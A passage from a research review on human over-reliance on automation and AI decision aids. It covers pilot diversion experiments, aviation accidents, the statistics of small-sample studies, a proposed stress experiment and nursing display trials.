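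The kind of advice also matters. Mosier and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on ice forming on an aircraft in flight. One display showed pilots the state of the aircraft, and another gave them instructions. Both improved performance when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots did worse with either display than with none, and worse with instructions than with status information. Sarter and Schroeder suggested that a pilot who receives an instruction may skip diagnosing the problem.

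Time pressure also reduced checking among professional pilots. In a 2007 experiment that Mosier describes, pilots had to diagnose a problem from cockpit information. They normally took longer and checked more when the indicators conflicted. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses, and these effects were worse when the indicators conflicted. This is good evidence for the stress hypothesis's claim about checking, but it does not show that hurried pilots followed a faulty aid more often. The FAA review predicted that they would do so in future cockpits.

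### Choosing an airport with AI support

When an airliner can't reach its destination, the pilots must choose another airport, weighing distance, fuel, weather and runways. Mosier and colleagues cite a 1994 flight-planning study in which a computer's early suggestion biased pilots towards it, even when the computer's limited model of the situation had produced a poor plan. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang, Feger and colleagues asked whether a different form of support would avoid this bias.

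They recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, nearly all of them first officers, with a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each pilot worked alone with a desktop flight simulator and a tablet listing nearby airports. The researchers assigned eight pilots to each of four versions of the tablet software:

- With no AI, the tablet showed only the table of airports and a map, and only once an emergency had begun.
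- The recommendation version ranked the airports after an emergency began and marked up to three as the best.
- The continuous version recommended nothing, but during normal flight and in the emergency it highlighted possible problems at each airport in yellow or red.
- The combined version gave highlights during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. Each pilot faced three situations in the same order. In the first, an engine failed after the plane left Geneva, and the system recommended a sensible airport, Paris Charles de Gaulle. In the second, a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea, and the system recommended Casablanca, the nearest option.

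The trap was in the third, where a power cut had closed Hamburg airport and the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. The system took no account of traffic, and Hanover was filling up with other flights diverted from Hamburg. The researchers had told pilots that the system ignored anything not shown in the table, and had encouraged them to consider other factors. If a pilot asked about traffic, the researchers replied that Hanover was running out of room. A pilot who still chose Hanover had therefore not considered traffic.

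| Support | Chose Hanover | Avoided it because of traffic | Avoided it for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuous | 4 of 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 5 | 0 |

Pilots who received recommendations tended to start from the suggested airports and look for something wrong with them, which Zhang and colleagues call backward reasoning. But the table contained no traffic information, so even a careful check of Hanover against the tablet would have found no problem. The two pilots in this group who considered traffic had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options first.

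The continuous version was meant to prevent this by keeping pilots familiar with nearby airports, so that they could reason forward from their own plan. This worked in the medical emergency, where several pilots had already settled on Casablanca before the passenger fell ill. It helped less when Hamburg closed, because pilots had prepared for an urgent landing and now needed an airport that suited the passengers and the airline.

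The highlights also introduced a bias. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red but made no recommendation. Pilots without AI dismissed the wet runway as unimportant, but one pilot with the highlights said that red "doesn't look so good" and that he had therefore looked at Hanover.

Five pilots in the combined-version group thought of the traffic, the same number as in the group with no AI. The rest of the gap between those groups comes from two pilots without AI who chose Berlin because it was closer, and so avoided the trap without noticing it. Such coincidences matter in groups of eight. Only the difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant, and the researchers tested only for an increase in over-reliance. If differences in either direction are counted, chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time, and the result would no longer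 be significant at the usual threshold after correcting for the three comparisons. The study supports the claim that recommendations can mislead professional pilots, but it can't rank the other two forms of support.

Pilots also fell into the trap when Hamburg closed, although they were under no time pressure and took their time deciding. In the medical emergency, the most urgent of the three situations, all but one of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight without AI. Because the system's advice there was reasonable, the experiment can't show whether urgency would have made pilots more likely to accept a bad recommendation.

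The study shows that a recommendation may not save time. After the engine failure, pilots with AI support decided roughly one and a half to two minutes faster than those without, whichever version of the support they had. In the medical emergency, the recommendation group was no faster than the pilots without AI, because they had to verify an answer they had not prepared for. The combined group was 82 seconds faster than the recommendation group, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

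Thirty of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was having the information in one place, which even the version without AI provided. Seventeen wanted recommendations or found them useful, and eleven did not. One pilot compared the problem to a captain who announces a choice before asking the first officer, who then tends to agree.

### When an aid takes over the response

Air traffic controllers watch for conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that will come too close to each other. In a simulation of this task, Loft (2023, *Automated decision aids*) found that people using an aid were more accurate than people working unaided when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong.

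Loft fitted an evidence accumulation model to participants' choices and response times to find out how they used the advice. In such models, evidence for each answer builds up until one answer reaches a threshold and triggers the response. The advice may only influence how a person builds up evidence from the aircraft on the screen, or it may have a more direct role, counting as evidence itself and pushing the person towards the threshold.

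When an aid was right 75% of the time, people mostly treated it as an adviser, but when it was right 95% of the time, they took its advice directly as evidence. People who did this more also reported more trust in the aid. The model is inferred from behaviour, but it gives a more exact account of what "relying on the machine" might mean than a questionnaire can.

A more accurate aid can be harder to supervise. In an invented example, a controller catches half the errors of an aid that is wrong 25 times in 100, but only one in five of the errors of an aid that is wrong five times in 100. About 12 errors get through with the less accurate aid and four with the more accurate one, so the more accurate aid is safer even though the controller checks it less well. A safety case that assumes the controller will catch half the errors of both aids would underestimate how many get through with the more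 accurate one.

When participants overruled wrong advice, they took longer than people who reached the same correct answer without an aid. A controller or pilot needs extra seconds to reject a command, so tests of unaided response time will underestimate how long this takes.

### Sriwijaya Air 182

Accidents attributed to over-reliance can involve different kinds of failure. Sriwijaya Air flight 182, a Boeing 737-500 bound from Jakarta to Pontianak, crashed into the sea on 9 January 2021, killing all 62 people on board, according to Aviation Safety Network. The crew failed to notice that an automatic system had stopped working properly; they were not following a wrong instruction.

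The faulty system in the Sriwijaya Air crash was the autothrottle, which moves the throttle levers to set engine power. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety agency, found that problems with it dating from 2013 remained unresolved, according to TimesLIVE's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022). After takeoff, the left lever moved back to 34% while the right stayed at about 92%.

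The split began as the aircraft climbed through 8,100 feet in a right turn to avoid weather, according to FlightGlobal. With less power on the left, the aircraft tended to roll left, and the autopilot held the control wheel to the right to counter this. A crew in a right turn might expect to see the wheel in roughly that position, so the correction helped to hide the fault. KNKT named confirmation bias as a factor: the pilots believed the aircraft was turning right as commanded when it was rolling left, according to AviationPros' *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash*. A monitoring system should have disconnected the autothrottle when the power became uneven, but did not do so in time.

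KNKT's *Final Report B735 (PK-CLC), en-route, NNW of Jakarta Indonesia, 9 January 2021* (2022) attributes the loss of control to the pilots' inattention to their main flight instruments. The aircraft began to descend from about 10,700 feet and hit the water 23 seconds later. The pilots could have checked the engine readings, thrust lever positions and roll angle, all in front of them. KNKT also named complacency as a possible factor and found that the airline had trained its pilots inadequately in upset recovery.

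Rules allow an airline to fly a 737 without a working autothrottle because the pilots can move the thrust levers by hand. That reasoning is sound when the autothrottle is off, since the pilots know they are setting the power and have to watch it. It is much weaker when a faulty autothrottle is on, because the pilots are backing up a system that appears to be working, like drivers using Level 2 automation.

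In an earlier crash, on 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into mountainous terrain near Strasbourg, France. Investigators believe that the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same two digits meant 3,300 feet per minute. Mosier uses the case to show how a cockpit can look consistent when it isn't. A more accurate autopilot would not have helped, because the autopilot was already doing exactly what the crew had set. The display needed to make the two settings look different.

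### The 737 MAX and the assumed pilot

In the 737 MAX crashes, the crews received many warnings and fought the automation. MCAS kept pushing the nose down because of false sensor data, and it could start again five seconds after a pilot had trimmed the nose back up. The manuals Boeing gave pilots before the first crash did not explain MCAS. Boeing and the FAA had relied too much on the crews, so it would be wrong to attribute the error to automation bias among the pilots.

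Boeing expected pilots to recognise the movement as a runaway stabiliser, a known fault with a memorised procedure, and to cut power to the trim motor if necessary. This was hard to recognise because a runaway stabiliser is described as moving continuously for no reason. MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts, and the other alerts suggested different faults. Boeing's simulator tests did not include those alerts, so they measured how quickly pilots responded when this was the only problem.

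In 2019 the NTSB recommended that the FAA make Boeing consider every alert a fault might set off, and how those alerts affect the crew's ability to recognise the fault and respond. The manufacturer would then have to test how pilots respond rather than assume it. The equivalent for an AI system would be to test it with the sensor failure likely to make its advice wrong, including the failure's other effects in the cockpit.

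Pilots may also forget "memory items", the steps they must perform from memory in an emergency. According to *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, airline pilots typically study them only before a proficiency check, every six or twelve months. Check results may therefore overstate what a pilot can recall on an ordinary flight months later.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reflex response to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. The muscles tense, the eyes blink and the heart rate jumps, and for a moment the person loses track of what they were doing. Surprise is a response to something unexpected, and it lasts longer, until the person can explain what happened. An alarm can startle a pilot who half expected it, and an autopilot that quietly does something odd can surprise a pilot without startling them.

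The startle reflex passes quickly, so in most emergencies surprise does more harm. A surprised pilot may do nothing while trying to understand what is happening, or may act at once on the first explanation that fits, as the first officer of TWA flight 843 did when he felt the stick shaker. The FAA review by Mosier and colleagues describes two habits that make a wrong first explanation hard to drop. People may fix their attention on one source of information and neglect others, and they may keep working on a task when a different one has become more important.

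Surprise also affects which errors a crew can catch. A false but familiar alert, as in the engine-fire trials, has a ready explanation, so the pilot has nothing to work out. The MAX crews had alerts that did not fit together, and making sense of them used up the time they had.

### Regulators, AI advice and smaller crews

Regulators have approached AI in the cockpit cautiously and mostly considered it separately from the question of how many pilots to require. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, sorts AI into three levels: systems that assist a person, systems that work with a person as a team, and systems that act largely on their own. In 2024 it published guidance on machine learning for the first two. A tool that recommends a diversion airport and leaves the choice to the pilot would count as assistance, the lowest level. Zhang's results suggest that such a tool can still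 change what pilots choose.

In July 2024 the FAA published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use, and the FAA plans to build on existing safety standards step by step. A system that keeps learning is harder to supervise, because a pilot's experience of where it goes wrong may be out of date.

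US airline rules require at least two pilots. In Europe, manufacturers have been interested in letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other rests. Researchers working for EASA reported in 2025 that they could not show this to be as safe in current cockpits as having two pilots at the controls. One of their concerns was the loss of cross-checking. Skitka's study of student pairs is weak evidence against that concern because the students had no crew training. Replacing the second pilot with an AI adviser would also remove a person who might notice when the adviser is wrong.

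## How far results from small laboratory samples generalise

Most experiments on over-reliance, like Skitka's study of student pairs, tested a few dozen people, often students, on a task that only partly resembles real work. An effect found this way may be due to chance, or it may be real in the people tested but disappear with other people, systems or settings. Researchers call the first problem replicability and the second generalisability, as in *Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging*. Recruiting more students helps only with replicability.

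### What 24 people can show

The Embry-Riddle project on stress and obedience, with 24 planned participants, is a useful example. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true effect is the size they assume. They often express that size in standard deviations, which measure how much individuals differ. If drivers' hesitation before obeying an instruction has a standard deviation of two seconds, an effect of half a standard deviation is one second.

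Elek's abstract does not make clear whether each person will drive under both levels of stress or only one. If 12 people drive under high stress and 12 under low stress, the difference between the groups has a standard error (its typical chance error) of √(2/12), or about 0.41 standard deviations. For 80% power, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero (Gelman and Carlin, 2014, *Beyond Power Calculations*). That comes to 1.14 standard deviations, and a correction for the small sample raises it to about 1.2. With an effect that large, the average high-stress driver would be more compliant than about 88% of the low-stress drivers. In the hesitation example, the effect would be 2.4 seconds.

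If all 24 people drive in both conditions, each person serves as their own comparison, and the study can detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations of the within-person change. But a driver who has caught a wrong instruction in the first drive will be looking for one in the second, so this design gains precision but loses the element of surprise.

Both figures are large for psychology. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments*, suggests 0.4 standard deviations as a first estimate of the smallest effect worth looking for. Detecting an effect of that size takes more than 50 people if each takes part in both conditions, and about 100 per group if each takes part in only one.

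Elek also predicts that stress will matter more when people believe the system is AI. This is an interaction, a difference between two differences, and it takes many more people to detect than a main effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why. With equal groups, an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect because it is estimated from four smaller groups instead of two larger ones. Gelman also thinks it reasonable to suppose that an interaction is half as large as the main effect. The ratio of effect to standard error is then a quarter as large, and because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, restoring that ratio takes 16 times as many people.

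The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction. The sample needed also varies with the interaction's shape, and *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* sets out 12 types. Each time the size of the interaction halves, the sample needed quadruples. In an example from *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, the sample rises from 664 people to 2,656 and then to 10,624. If Elek's 24 drivers form four groups of six, the project will have 80% power to detect an interaction only if it is at least about 2.4 standard deviations, which is implausibly large.

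A small sample can still establish a very large effect. All 26 people in the main evacuation experiment followed the robot, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 100% for the true rate. If the true rate were 87%, all 26 would follow only about one time in 40, so lower rates fit the result poorly. But the interval applies only to people like those volunteers, in that building, with that robot, and it doesn't account for whether they believed the smoke was real.

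Intervals also show how little some negative results rule out. On the Volvo test track, 30% of drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, against 26% of those who did not have to. The interval for the difference runs from 17 percentage points fewer crashes to 25 more, so a study of 76 drivers cannot rule out that holding the wheel helps a good deal or does harm. In the study of diversion airports, six of the eight pilots who got recommendations fell into the trap, and the interval for that rate runs from 35% to 97%.

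### Why small studies exaggerate

When a small study gives a significant result, it usually overestimates the effect. Suppose the true effect of stress is 0.4 standard deviations, and researchers compare two groups of 12. The study's power, or its chance of giving a significant result, is only about 15%. The observed difference must reach about 0.85 standard deviations to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction is at least twice the true effect. If journals and news reports mostly cover significant results, readers will mostly see exaggerated estimates.

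Gelman and Carlin call the average overestimate among significant results the exaggeration ratio. It becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%. Below about 10%, significant results also become likely to point in the wrong direction. Their main example is a study of 2,972 Americans in which the most attractive parents were eight percentage points more likely to have a daughter as their first child. Other research on the sex of babies suggests that any real difference is well under one point. Even if it were a full point, the sample was so small for an effect of that size that a significant result would be eight times too large on average and have a 19% chance of pointing the wrong way.

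Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, criticises the calculation and points out that Gelman has said he would not use it in practice, although the 2014 paper recommended it both before and after collecting data. The result also depends on the true effect the researcher assumes, which Gelman and Carlin call the largest challenge. Nobody has a good outside estimate of how much acute stress changes reliance on a machine, so the exaggeration in any one stress experiment is unknown.

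Attempts to repeat published work suggest that published effects are often exaggerated. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, 2026), Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers. About half of the papers replicated. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was inevitable because the team retested only positive results. The replication rate for human factors research may also be different. A correlation of 0.10 is roughly a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, which takes nearly 800 people to detect.

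Generalising from a subgroup is riskier still, because each subgroup has fewer people than the whole sample and researchers can divide a sample in many ways. With ten independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is about 40%. In the cortisol experiment with military volunteers, the only sign that stress lowered reliance came from a subgroup of the men.

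An effect that is significant in one group but not in another doesn't by itself show that the groups differ, though people tend to conclude that it does. Suppose stress lowers reliance by 10 points among men and by 5 among women, each with a standard error of 4. The first result is significant and the second isn't, but the difference between them is 5 points with a standard error of 5.7, which could easily be due to chance.

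Testing such a difference properly takes a large sample. If a study with 100 people in two groups has 80% power to detect an effect, then according to the research-methods blog Data Colada, a study with four groups needs 800 people to show that some other factor reduces the effect by 70%. The cortisol experiment had 80 people, and only 17 of them were not men.

### Students and professionals

Participants in these experiments are often young and recruited locally. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) reports a simulator study of 41 people from a local university. Their average age was 23, and they had been driving for an average of 3.6 years.

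Professionals may be less prone to automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed studies of people who used AI to analyse data and looked at why some studies found automation bias and others didn't. Five of the studies that found it used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in the decisions and an incentive to finish quickly. Two more gave experts a task from outside their work. Three others tested experts on familiar tasks and found much weaker bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on familiar tasks.

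This pattern suggests that convenience samples overstate the problem, but the evidence is weak. The review compares separate studies that used different systems and counted errors differently, and its breakdown covers ten studies, although the text gives nine as the number that found automation bias. Only 12 of the 41 papers tested the experts the system was meant for. The tasks came from fields such as medicine and education, where people can often take their time.

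The aviation evidence is a reason for caution, because the pilots who shut down a healthy engine after a false fire alert were also experts doing their own job.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) made the largest direct comparison of military trainees and civilians in *What is Human in Judgment*. They gave the same online task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries, matched to the cadets on age and university education. Participants looked at an aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and judged from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then offered an identification, and participants could change their answer.

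On the easier images, where people had enough information to check the advice, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials where the AI was right. Among trials with wrong advice, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

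The researchers' description of the adviser also affected cadets. They switched in 8.5% of trials when told it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The description made almost no difference to members of the public.

Kahn and colleagues partly credit military training for the gap between the cadets and the public, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and many people learned about AI in between. Only 45% of the cadets invited completed the survey. The cadets also identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, while the public identified 52%, about what guessing would give, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend an answer. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but five practice images are a crude measure of skill.

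Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates how often they overruled the AI, because it seems to include everyone who kept their first answer when the AI was right, even if that answer already agreed with the AI. Cadets who got 77% of the practice images right are very unlikely to have disagreed with a correct adviser in almost half of all trials. The survey is therefore better evidence about accepting wrong advice than about overruling good advice. It also covers only commission errors and used no stressor beyond the short viewing time.

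### Errors every few minutes and errors once in years

An experiment has to produce errors quickly, so researchers make the machine fail often. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events out of 100, and the robot in the drone experiments gave random advice. A driver on a real motorway might go months without a take-over request, but in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), each participant took over from the car in nine scenarios, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the session began.

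Frequent failures keep people alert and teach them that the machine is fallible. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), another simulator study of take-overs, some participants could predict roughly when the next take-over would come, even though the researchers had lengthened the automated stretches in one experiment. The researchers acknowledge that drivers on real roads might react more slowly.

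This gap probably leads experiments to understate over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Loft's air traffic experiment, in which people treated a more accurate aid's advice as evidence in itself, is consistent with this. Neither result shows how fast checking declines over years, which laboratory sessions are too short to measure.

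Rare errors are also harder to study with small samples. Each participant can encounter a first failure only once and so provides only one observation, which means researchers can't make up for a small sample by showing everyone 50 errors.

### Laboratory stress and real danger

Having to talk to judges, as in the cortisol experiment, makes people uneasy, but they don't fear for their lives. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a simulator study of drivers taking over from automation, lists the emotional consequences and pressures that a simulator leaves out. The researchers expect real drivers to vary more and possibly to respond later, but they did not test anyone on a road.

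The timing of stress also matters. Cortisol takes minutes to rise after a threat begins, so it can't explain what a pilot does in the first 25 seconds of an emergency. Adrenaline and heart rate rise much faster. People who face judges and then work with an AI in an experiment are more like a dispatcher in the second hour of a disaster than like the crew at Abidjan.

Real danger could make people rely on AI too much or too little. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. This was under-reliance, the opposite of what the stress hypothesis predicts. One accident can't show what stress usually does, and the crew had reasons for their mistake besides fear.

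### Simulators and real vehicles

A driving simulator has absolute validity if measurements of driving in it match those on the road. It has relative validity if the numbers differ but follow the same pattern, so that whatever slows drivers in the simulator also slows them on the road. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covers 44 direct comparisons of simulated and real driving, on measures such as speed, lane position and errors. About half showed absolute or relative validity, and a third produced results that were not valid. More realistic simulators were not consistently better.

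Most of those comparisons don't cover taking over from automation. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) tested this directly in *Transition to Manual*, asking 26 people in a simulator and 12 in a Tesla on an English motorway to hand control to the car and take it back, with a prompt every 30 to 45 seconds. The typical driver took control back in 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road.

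Eriksson and colleagues conclude that the simulator has high relative validity because response times in the two settings were strongly correlated, but this is limited evidence. They sorted each set of times from shortest to longest before correlating them, and two sorted lists nearly always correlate strongly. The result therefore shows that the times had a similar spread, but not that the same things slowed people down. Part of the 1.5-second gap may also come from the controls, since drivers had to press a button on a central screen in the simulator but could brake or turn the wheel in the Tesla. The Tesla drivers also had extra training, which the insurers required, and a safety driver sat beside them.

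Wintersberger, Schartmüller and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Imminent Take-Over Requests With Real Automation on a Test Track*, also found faster reactions in a real car. Their 22 participants each responded to four urgent take-over requests. Their prior activity hardly affected their reaction times, but those who had been reading on a handheld device controlled the car worse. Simulators may therefore overstate how long people take to react, and reaction time alone does not measure all of the danger.

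The more serious gap is in the situations researchers choose to simulate. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience*, point out that 96% of 129 take-over studies used a simulator and that the typical time from warning to hazard was seven seconds. A car travelling at 120 km/h that could recognise an obstacle 233 metres away, early enough to give that warning, should also be able to brake by itself. In addition, 93% of the take-over times followed a request to the driver, whereas humans initiated three-quarters of the 159,840 recorded occasions when a test vehicle's automation was switched off on real roads.

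Real cars can also give much shorter warnings than laboratory experiments do. In tests for *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars alerted the driver about half a second before they left their lane. Experiments with a seven-second warning can't show how drivers would cope with so little time.

De Winter and colleagues also found that participants typically drove for less than an hour, including practice, so they had little time to get drowsy. Simulators may therefore make people look faster than they would be on a real journey, which is the opposite of the bias in the two comparisons with real cars. Nobody knows which bias is larger. Simulator take-over times are better for comparing warning designs than for deciding how many seconds a driver needs.

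### AI systems that have changed

In many experiments on AI advice, researchers scripted the advice themselves. The results are less dated than they might seem, because they concern how people respond to advice of a given quality, and the script sets that quality.

However, Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now tend to be plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. Volunteers could see that something was wrong when the robot circled in the wrong room, but a wrong answer in fluent, confident language gives no such clue. Someone who catches obvious errors may miss plausible ones, so a high catch rate with a system that fails obviously shouldn't count towards a safety case for one that fails plausibly.

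Results with real systems go out of date faster. How often ChatGPT gave bad instructions to people treating a bleeding mannequin is now mainly of historical interest, but the trouble those people had carrying out good instructions probably still matters, because it depended on them and on the voice line. Better systems also make fewer errors for people to learn from, so a rare first failure is the more relevant case to test.

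### A study that could settle the question

No experiment so far has both measured stress in professionals and tested how they respond to an AI's first failure. Such an experiment, perhaps with airline pilots or emergency dispatchers, could settle whether stress makes people accept more of an AI's errors.

Each person would first use an AI adviser for several sessions, ideally over a few weeks, in which it was always right. Researchers would then randomly assign people at each site to a stressed or a calm group. Shortly before the last session, the stressed group would go through a procedure known to raise cortisol, and the calm group would go through a similar one without the threat. Both groups would have the same task, workload and time limit, so that only stress differed. Researchers would check whether the procedure had worked by taking saliva samples before and after it and measuring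 heart rate. During the last session, the AI would make one serious mistake that the person could detect from information on the screen.

The main result would be the share of each group that acted on the AI's mistake. Researchers would also count how often people rejected correct advice in the same session, because a stressed group that rejected more advice, right or wrong, would not be safer. Beforehand, they should check that professionals without the AI, calm or stressed, hardly ever make that mistake. Otherwise they might confuse poorer thinking under stress with greater obedience to the AI, a possibility that the chatbot experiments raised.

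The sample size needed depends on how often calm people accept the error. On the Volvo track, 28% of drivers failed to avoid the object, so 30% is a reasonable guess for that rate. The table gives the number of people needed for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level.

| Share accepting the error when calm | Share when stressed | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 93 | 186 |
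| 30% | 45% | 163 | 326 |
| 30% | 40% | 356 | 712 |

With two groups of 12, the study would have 80% power only if stress raised the share from 30% to about 85%.

A rise of 15 points would mean that 50% more errors got through, which is enough to change a safety case. This supports using the middle row. Some people will guess the purpose of the study, drop out or show no rise in cortisol. Researchers should keep those whose cortisol doesn't rise in the main analysis, since removing them would undo the random assignment. They should still allow for losing about a fifth of the sample, which means recruiting about 410 people. If stress made no difference, the remaining 326 would still be enough to rule out a rise of much more than 10 points.

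Recruiting that many professionals would require several airlines or dispatch centres, since the airport study had only 32. Using several sites would also show whether the result held across employers and equipment. Airlines already bring their pilots into simulators for regular checks, which would make recruitment easier. However, pilots expect things to go wrong during a check, so the error would have to come in a separate session that they thought was routine. Participants could tell colleagues about the error, so each site should use several versions of it and test people within a short period.

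The researchers should preregister the study by publishing the hypothesis, main measure, sample size and rules for excluding people before they collect any data. They would then have to label any later finding about men, women or experienced staff as exploratory. It would be better to run the simple version first, before adding a second factor such as time pressure. Testing whether time pressure changes the effect of stress by the same 15 points would take about four times as many people, and 16 times as many if the change were half that size.

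The study would still not put anyone in danger, so researchers could follow it with smaller tests in moving vehicles to get closer to real work. *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving* describes one such test. DEKRA, a German vehicle-testing company, and the Technical University of Dresden had 49 people drive for 40 minutes on a closed track. They recorded heart rate and eye movements when the car unexpectedly asked the driver to take over. Heart rate also rises with effort, so it can't identify fear on its own. But if drivers on the track showed a bodily response like that of the stressed pilots in the simulator, applying the simulator result to the road would be more reasonable.

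## Presenting advice so that people can catch errors

Whether or not stress makes people follow wrong advice more often, a useful display puts the evidence against a wrong answer where the person will see it and lets them check it in the time they have. Most experiments on such displays have tested calm students at a computer, so they are better evidence about which designs help people judge advice than about which would still work in an emergency.

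### Nurses and a solid red bar

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, published one of the largest of these experiments in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses judged which patients were likely to need urgent care. Each person reviewed 10 historical cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They performed well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

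Everyone saw a chart of the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and basic details. One condition included only the chart. In the others, an AI system added the predicted percentage chance of an emergency, notes pointing to relevant data in the chart, or both. The prediction appeared in a solid red bar.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that accurate AI predictions improved people's performance by 50% to 60%, while the worst predictions degraded it by 96% to 120%. These percentages are relative to how well people distinguished emergencies from other cases without AI. If nurses without AI rated emergencies three points higher than other cases on average, a 100% loss would mean that they rated both the same, and a 120% loss would mean that they rated emergencies slightly lower than other cases.

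When the bar was on the screen, the notes made almost no difference, even when the data they pointed to did not support the prediction. People can read the bar at a glance, but the notes are useful only to someone who compares them with the chart. Without the bar, the notes had a similar but weaker effect than the bar did, helping when the AI was right and misleading people when it was wrong. The algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy on their own, and on those cases a misleading prediction made the nurses fail too.

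Only 12 participants were licensed nurses, so the results mainly describe students. The participants also had no patient to look at, whereas a nurse on a ward would check a doubtful score by looking at the patient.

Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) summarises two minimum requirements for AI in safety-critical work that the researchers draw from the results. Evaluators should test people and the AI together, and they should test with good, mediocre and poor AI output. The team has used this method, which it calls Joint Activity Testing, since 2020. Testers choose realistic cases of increasing difficulty, including some that the algorithm gets badly wrong. They measure how people perform with the algorithm's help and report the results separately for each level of output quality.

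A single average would hide the harm done by misleading predictions. In an invented example, a system makes good predictions in 90 cases out of 100 and improves performance on them by 60%. In the other 10, its predictions are misleading and performance falls by 110%. The average gain of 43% looks excellent, but in those 10 cases people do worse than if they had ignored the patient's chart.

The researchers add that developers should fix the failures a test uncovers and also help people recognise and recover from unexpected errors, because real work will produce failures that no test included. Joint tests are slow and expensive, and most of the team's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants, which is enough to reveal a collapse like the one in the nursing study but not a modest effect.

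The first of the team's draft design principles is that a machine should show people where its assessment doesn't match reality, even when the software can't detect the mismatch. A display can do this by showing the software's inputs. If a sensor slips off a patient's finger, the software may treat the low reading as real, but a nurse who sees the reading beside the score can check the finger.

### Reasons and raw data

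Showing how a system reached its advice should help people find a faulty step. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested this with 131 students, who chose between two unmanned vehicles on each of 200 missions. An aid recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time. For half the missions, students saw only how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. For the other half, they also saw its calculations as bar charts, with a symbol for each condition it had counted, such as rain. If the aid had overlooked a condition, that condition's symbol was missing, so students could spot the mistake.

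With the fuller display, students accepted 91% of the correct advice instead of 86%, decided about a second faster and reported a lower workload. But they were hardly better at catching wrong advice, rejecting 73% of it instead of 72%. They had up to 25 seconds per mission. In the earlier experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, similar information did not make up for a 12-second limit.

Explanations seem to help when checking them is easier than working out the answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only in that case. Extra detail can do harm when the aid is often wrong. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, people raised more false alarms with a transparent aid than with an opaque one when the aid was right 33% or 66% of the time, but there was no difference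 when it was right 83% of the time.

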